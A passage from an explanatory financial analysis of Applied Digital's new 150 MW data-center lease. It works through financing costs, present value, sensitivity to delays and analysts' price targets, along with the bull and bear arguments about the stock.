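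The three larger campuses need about $1.9 billion on top of their debt. That is nearly half of the company's market capitalization on Monday evening. Applied Digital could use its cash or draw on Macquarie's facility instead of selling that much stock. The facility doesn't dilute the listed shares, but it carries a dividend of about 12%.

### The new lease in its first full year

The next table follows the rent from the new building through each claim. It rests on these assumptions:

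- The whole 150 MW is open, and the tenant pays $231 million.
- Applied Digital keeps 90% of the rent after operating costs.
- Lenders provide $1.59 billion, and Macquarie provides the remaining $210 million at 12%.
- Macquarie also receives 15% of what is left.
- The building adds nothing to company overheads or taxes, and the company repays no principal that year.

| First year | Borrowing at 7% | Borrowing at 9.25% | Borrowing at 9.6% |
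|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $231 million | $231 million | $231 million |
| Operating costs | −$23 million | −$23 million | −$23 million |
| **NOI** | **$208 million** | **$208 million** | **$208 million** |
| Interest | −$111 million | −$147 million | −$153 million |
| Preferred dividend | −$25 million | −$25 million | −$25 million |
| Macquarie's 15% | −$11 million | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| **Left for Applied Digital** | **$61 million** | **$30 million** | **$26 million** |
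| **Per share (302 million shares)** | **20 cents** | **10 cents** | **8 cents** |

Shareholders would get 26 cents of each dollar of rent at the June interest rate and 11 cents at the December one. Their portion would grow later if the rent rises by 3% a year, because the interest stays flat until the notes mature. If the rent is a level $300 million from the start, they would get 38 cents a share in the first year at 7% and 26 cents at 9.6%.

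Repaying the debt would take most of this money. At 7% interest, Applied Digital would pay $158 million a year in principal and interest to clear $1.59 billion in equal payments over the 18-year lease. After the preferred dividend and Macquarie's 15%, about 7 cents a share would remain in the first year. At 9.6%, the yearly payment would be $189 million, and the building's remaining income would fall about $6 million short of covering the preferred dividend.

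Applied Digital can postpone repayment by selling new notes when the old ones mature. Each percentage point difference in the new rate would change the yearly interest by about $16 million, or roughly 4 to 5 cents a share after subtracting Macquarie's part.

### Present value

A dollar of rent in 2045 is worth much less than a dollar today, so the $5.4 billion total says little about the lease's value. Net present value converts every future payment into today's money and subtracts the cost of the building:

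**present value = payment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years until payment**

At a discount rate of 10%, $208 million received two years from now is worth $172 million today.

The discount rate should reflect the returns that the company's lenders and investors require. If 88% of the money for the building is borrowed at 7% and the rest costs 12%, the weighted average is about 8%. If the borrowing rate is 9.6%, the average is about 10%. The 12% row below is for shareholders who want a higher return for the risk.

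The calculation assumes that Applied Digital spends the $1.8 billion evenly over the next 18 months and that the building opens all at once in mid-2028. NOI starts at $208 million and rises 3% a year for 18 years. The second column assumes the building is worth nothing after that, and the third assumes it is worth $900 million, half its cost. The last column also assumes the building ends up worth nothing, but delays all the rent by a year.

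| Discount rate | No value after year 18 | Building worth $900 million after year 18 | One-year delay, no value after year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $510 million | $710 million | $350 million |
| **10%** | **$200 million** | **$340 million** | **$30 million** |
| 12% | −$50 million | $50 million | −$220 million |

Borrowing costs rose between June and December, which moves the estimate from roughly the 8% row to the 10% row. With the same tenant and rent, that removes about $310 million of value, or 60%, if the building is worthless at the end.

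At 10%, the lease's value is close to or somewhat above the $0.2 billion of extra market capitalization that remained on Tuesday. Justifying Monday's close, $0.7 billion above Friday's, would require borrowing at June's lower rates and a building that still has half its value after 18 years. The roughly $0.9 billion added at Monday's widely reported high of $14.44 is more than any figure in the table. Macquarie would also receive 15% of any gain through its common stake, which reduces the range at 10% to $170 million to $290 million, or about 56 to 95 cents a share.

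Construction cost is the biggest uncertainty in these figures. If construction cost $10 million per MW instead of $12 million, the lease would be worth about $280 million more at the 10% discount rate. The lower cost could be closer to the truth if JPMorgan's estimate includes interest during construction, because discounting already accounts for financing costs. A level rent of $300 million would add about $140 million to the lease's value.

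If the tenant renewed for all 15 extra years and rent kept rising by 3% a year, those years would be worth about $520 million today, discounted at 10% a year. Added to the $200 million for the base term, that would match Monday's gain. But the tenant doesn't have to decide until the 2040s, and much of the cooling and power equipment will probably need replacing by then.

### What a year's delay does to the value

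A delay would make the lease less valuable because Applied Digital would already have spent the construction money. If the building opens in mid-2029 instead of mid-2028, the company still collects 18 years of rent, but every payment arrives a year later. At a 10% discount rate, that lowers the lease's net present value by about $170 million, which is most of that value if the building is counted as worth nothing when the lease ends. The loss would be smaller if some of the construction spending also moved back.

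In cash terms, the company would owe another $111 million to $153 million of interest with no rent from the building to cover it. That is 37 to 51 cents a share, compared with the 8 to 20 cents the building would contribute in its first full year at a starting rent of $231 million. If the new notes carry a completion guarantee like the one for Delta Forge 1, the parent company would have to supply any money its subsidiary needed to finish the work.

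A 10% cost overrun would hurt shareholders about as much as a year's delay. It would add $180 million to the bill, or nearly $170 million in today's money, and the reports on the lease mention no rent increase to offset it.

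## How analysts and investors valued the contracts

The most common argument for buying Applied Digital's shares in November was that its contracts were worth about ten times its market capitalization. Adding the company's debt and the money it still has to raise for construction to its market capitalization removes most of that gap. On that basis, Monday's closing price valued the finished data centers at about ten times their yearly net operating income. Brokers' targets of $22 to $90 a share depend heavily on how far that multiple rises.

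### Contracted revenue and market capitalization

On 24 November, Sirois compared Applied Digital's market capitalization with its contracted lease revenue. The market capitalization was about $4.18 billion, or 11.6% of the $36 billion in leases that the company had reported in October. The new lease raised contracted revenue to about $41.6 billion, about ten times the market capitalization.

Market capitalization is the current price of what remains for shareholders after the company pays lenders and other claimants. Contracted revenue is the total rent over 15 or 18 years, before operating costs, interest and the cost of the buildings. When the two are compared, even leases that lose money could make Applied Digital's shares look cheaper.

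Market capitalization plus the $6.4 billion of debt comes to $10.6 billion, and contracted revenue is 3.9 times that total. This ratio is still too favorable, because the debt so far has paid for only some of the leased buildings. The table adds the other claims and the funding still to come, using the amounts from the previous section.

| Claim on the finished buildings | Amount | Running total | Contracted revenue ÷ running total |
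|---|---|---|---|
| Market capitalization at Monday's close | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 10.0 |
| Debt at the end of August | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | 3.9 |
| Outside investors' stake, mostly Macquarie's | $2.0 billion | $12.6 billion | 3.3 |
| Financing for three campuses (JPMorgan's estimate) | $9.7 billion | $22.3 billion | 1.9 |
| Cost of the new building | $1.8 billion | **$24.1 billion** | **1.7** |

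Once all the leases are running, they should bring in an average of about $2.7 billion a year in rent, leaving $2.4 billion in net operating income. That income is a yield of about 10% on $24.1 billion. Lenders to Delta Forge 1 earn about 9.6% and get paid first, so 10% is not an obvious bargain for shareholders.

This rough estimate combines figures from different months and gives no value to ChronoScale, bitcoin hosting or future leases. It also assumes that construction will use all of the company's $3.7 billion in cash and restricted cash. If construction used none of it, the yield would be about 12%.

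### Multiples of sales

Investors often value a company without profits by dividing its market capitalization by its sales. At Monday's close, Applied Digital traded at 4.1 times forward sales (the revenue analysts expect over the next 12 months), compared with a three-year average of 11, according to Scott.

This ratio also leaves out debt. A multiple of 4.1 implies expected sales of about $1.0 billion, so market capitalization plus debt is more than ten times expected sales. The company had much less debt for most of the past three years, so the old average of 11 left out less debt.

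The sales figure also mixes long-term rent with one-time fit-out work, which supplied $183.5 million of the August quarter's revenue, more than half. Scott put the multiple of past sales at 14.2 in September, and by 19 November it was 4.8, according to Prior. Between the two dates, the share price roughly halved and the past year's sales rose by more than 40%, largely because of fit-out work. Removing the August quarter's fit-out revenue would raise the November multiple from 4.8 to about 6.

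Forward sales cover the next 12 months, so they will not include the new lease until a year before its first rent in 2028. Until then, any rise in the share price because of the lease will make the shares look more expensive relative to forward sales.

Using a later year's forecast avoids that problem, but the result depends on the chosen multiple of sales. Analysts expected revenue of $1.95 billion in the year to May 2028, and Scott multiplied that by a five-year average of 7.7 times sales to get about $50 a share. The same forecast gives $26 a share at 4.1 times sales and $71 at 11 times. All three results assume the company issues no more shares. With 20% more shares, the $50 would fall to about $41.

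The analysts who raised their revenue forecasts for that year also cut their profit forecasts. In three months, the average forecast fell from a profit of 13 cents a share to a loss of 78 cents. A valuation based on a multiple of sales doesn't reflect this change, because a dollar of revenue adds the same amount to it whether or not that dollar goes to interest.

### The shares as a call option

Sirois buys more Applied Digital shares whenever they fall, and calls the gap between the contracts' value and the company's market capitalization "my call option". A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price by a set date. If the asset is worth less than that price on that date, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only what they paid for the option.

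The shares of an indebted company have a similar payoff, as the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes pointed out in 1973. When the debt falls due, shareholders can repay it and keep the assets, or they can leave the assets to the lenders:

**value left for shareholders = value of the assets − debt, or zero if the debt is larger**

The debt corresponds to the strike price, and the data centers are the underlying asset. The data centers are worth far less than the total rent they will earn, so the gap Sirois describes is not itself the value of an option.

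Buyers who want a higher yield pay less for the same income, and the next table shows how sharply this can change the value left for shareholders. The finished buildings' value is the $2.4 billion of yearly NOI divided by each yield, and the $19.9 billion of other claims in the earlier table is then subtracted.

| Yield buyers require | Value of the finished buildings | Left for shareholders | Per share |
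|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $30.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $35 |
| 9% | $27.1 billion | $7.2 billion | $24 |
| **10%** | **$24.4 billion** | **$4.5 billion** | **$15** |
| 11% | $22.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $8 |
| 12% | $20.4 billion | $0.5 billion | about $1.50 |

If the required yield rises from 10% to 11%, the value of the buildings falls by 9% and the value of the shares falls by half, and at 13% the shares are worth nothing.

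The analogy is imperfect. An ordinary option has a fixed strike price, but Applied Digital's debt will grow by billions of dollars before the buildings are finished, and Macquarie's claim grows by about 12% a year. New shares would also divide the payoff among more shareholders.

Because each building has its own notes, shareholders could lose one building to its lenders without losing the others. The December notes, for instance, have first claim on the assets of the Delta Forge 1 subsidiaries, according to secwatch.observer. But the parent company's completion guarantee weakens this protection for shareholders during construction, when it is most useful.

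Even if the option analogy were perfect, investors could still pay too much for the shares. Sirois's stronger arguments concern the business itself. Base rent produced $58.8 million of NOI in the August quarter, at an 89% margin. The shares also traded at 2.35 times book value (assets minus debts, as recorded in the accounts), compared with 6.75 times for CoreWeave. Sirois added that borrowing was getting cheaper, but the 8.5% December notes contradicted this two weeks later.

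### Analysts' price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually a year from now. The table lists the latest reported targets from nine brokers. The last column reverses the calculation above to show what yield on the finished buildings would justify each target with today's share count.

| Broker | Target | Previous target | Rating | Date in 2026 | Yield that would justify it |
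|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild & Co Redburn | $22 | – | Neutral | September | 9.2% |
| **Roth Capital** | **$28** | **$35** | – | **24 November** | **8.6%** |
| **Lucid Capital** | **$40** | **$83** | **Buy** | **23 November** | **7.6%** |
| Morgan Stanley | $41 | – | Equal-Weight (neutral) | October | 7.6% |
| B. Riley | $51 | $75 | Buy | 30 October | 6.9% |
| Wells Fargo | $55 | – | Overweight (buy) | October | 6.7% |
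| Needham | $70 | $70 | Buy | 24 November | 6.0% |
| JonesTrading | $70 | $70 | Buy | 24 November | 6.0% |
| Lake Street | $90 | $90 | – | October | 5.2% |

*Analyst Sees 393% Upside In Applied Digital* (Prior, 2026) gives the October figures for Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Lake Street. Moadel reported that Needham and JonesTrading kept their price targets the day after the lease.

Yields of 5% or 6% are well below what Applied Digital pays to borrow. The analysts with the highest targets are probably counting leases that the company hasn't signed yet. Management wants 3.5 to 4 GW in operation by the end of 2030, more than twice what it has under lease. These analysts may also expect buyers to accept lower yields once the buildings are open and the construction risk is gone.

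JonesTrading analyst Kevin Dede based his $70 price target on the company's shift toward AI data centers and investment-grade customers, according to StockStory's *Why Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). The November lease fits that reasoning because it added another contract with an investment-grade customer.

Analysts cut their price targets more slowly than the shares fell. Needham raised its target from $66 to $83 the day after the Delta Forge 2 lease in June, according to Bannon (2026), in *Needham & Company LLC Increases Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Price Target to $83.00*. Garza (2026), in *Analysts Set Applied Digital Corporation (NASDAQ:APLD) Target Price at $70.56*, reported that average target for 17 firms in late July. By late October the average was $62.44, 12% lower than in July, although the shares had lost more than 60% since mid-June. The number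 of sell ratings had fallen from two to none.

An average target more than three times the share price means either investors or analysts were badly wrong. Later cuts suggest that many of the targets were out of date. B. Riley lowered its target by about a third, and Lucid halved its own.

### Why a good lease came with lower targets

Lucid cut its price target on the day of the lease, and Roth cut its own the next day. Scott reported that Roth still welcomed the lease because the higher rent per MW supported its long-held view of where Applied Digital's rents were heading.

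A price target values the whole company, and one lease is a small part of it. At December's borrowing cost, the new lease is worth roughly 56 to 95 cents a share. If investors want a yield of 9% instead of 8% on all the buildings, each share is worth about $11 less. A broker could count the lease at full value and still cut its target by far more because financing had become more expensive. This is the most likely explanation for Lucid's $43 cut.

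Analysts may also have already included the lease in their valuations. Scott wrote in September that management was in advanced talks with two potential customers, for about 100 MW and 150 MW, and the November lease covers 150 MW.

Lucid halved its price target to $40 but could keep its Buy rating, because the rating depends on how the target compares with the current price. The new target was still 227% above Tuesday's close of $12.22.

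### The case against the shares

Alex Haissl of Redburn was the most skeptical analyst in the table. He set his $22 target when the shares were trading at about $25. By Tuesday's close the target was 80% above the share price, so investors had become much more pessimistic than he had been.

Two rating services had recommended selling in June, when the shares were near their peak. Scott reported that Zacks, which ranks stocks mainly by changes in earnings forecasts, gave Applied Digital its lowest rank when the company was valued at $13 billion. Weiss Ratings' *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD) Down 9.1%* gave the company a D and a Sell recommendation because of its losses, but rated its solvency as good. Both recommendations look right in hindsight, but Weiss had rated the shares no higher than D all year, so it also missed their rise to the May peak.

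Short sellers had bet against about a fifth of the shares by mid-November. US rules don't require them to identify themselves publicly, and some may have been hedging other investments, so it is hard to infer their reasons from the total.

Credit investors worried about how many bonds Applied Digital would issue. Moadel (2026) reported in *Applied Digital Sinks 4% as Rotation Out of Debt-Funded AI Builders Extends* that JPMorgan's credit analysts cut the company's project bonds from Overweight to Neutral in mid-October. The analysts expected the company to sell so much new debt that it would hold down the price of the existing bonds. This is a milder concern than default, but it is bad for shareholders because the company has to offer higher interest to find enough buyers.

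Other developers were borrowing at the same time. *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds* (MATR, 2026), a repost of a Forbes article, reported that sales of speculative-grade bonds for US data centers had reached $37 billion by late October, more than four times the total for 2025, and that some yielded more than 10%. In June, by contrast, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) described lenders as rapidly lowering what they charged for AI risk.

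Demand for AI is the largest worry, because weak demand would hurt new leases, renewals and tenants' credit at the same time. On 4 December Applied Digital fell 10.4% to $14.49. Scott attributed most of the selloff to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck near $50 billion for about two months. The shares were still above their close on the day of the lease.

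### The bulls' replies

On the October earnings call, chief financial officer Saidal Mohmand answered the concern about interest rates by saying the company doesn't sign leases where a "100 basis point move" (one percentage point) "would impact our economics".

For the new building, one more percentage point of interest would cost shareholders 4 to 5 cents a share each year, out of about 20 cents in the first full year at June's rate. The lease would still be profitable, so Mohmand is right in that sense, but shareholders would lose more than a fifth of their income from it. The effective rate on the company's notes rose by more than one point between June and December, by about 2.6 points.

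Cummins and his co-founder Jason Zhang backed their optimism by buying about $6.7 million of shares near the October low, according to Prior. Insider Monkey's *Applied Digital’s $5.4 Billion AI Lease Puts Construction Financing in Focus* ranked the company ninth among AI infrastructure stocks by popularity with hedge funds. The ranking is weak evidence of optimism among hedge funds, because they disclose their holdings weeks late and don't have to disclose bets against the same stock.

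### What would change their minds

Few analysts said what result would change their minds, but the same events would test their arguments. Scott's test was whether new debt would cost closer to 7% or 9.25%, and the pricing of the December notes supported the bears' view. The next test is the financing planned for early 2027. Completing it would also reduce the supply of new bonds still to come, which had worried JPMorgan.

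The results due in January will show whether base rent has risen well above $65.8 million a quarter. Scott reported in September that management aims to reach NOI at an annual rate of $1 billion within a year. In the August quarter, base rent generated NOI at an annual rate of about $235 million. If the company opens the 600 MW it has promised by the autumn of 2027, its leases should produce about $1.3 billion a year, so it could miss part of that schedule and still reach the goal. Falling well short of the goal would undermine the bulls' claim that the shares are cheap only because the buildings aren't finished.

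Haissl's doubts would ease if Applied Digital kept opening buildings on time, secured grid connections and signed more of its pipeline. The company signed part of that pipeline with the November lease, but the 100 MW expansion is still outstanding. Moadel said the shares could return to $20 through more hyperscaler leases and clean execution, and that the main obstacles were debt and new shares. By the yield calculation above, a $20 share price would require buyers to accept a yield of about 9.4% on the finished buildings, less than one percentage point below the yield at Tuesday's close.
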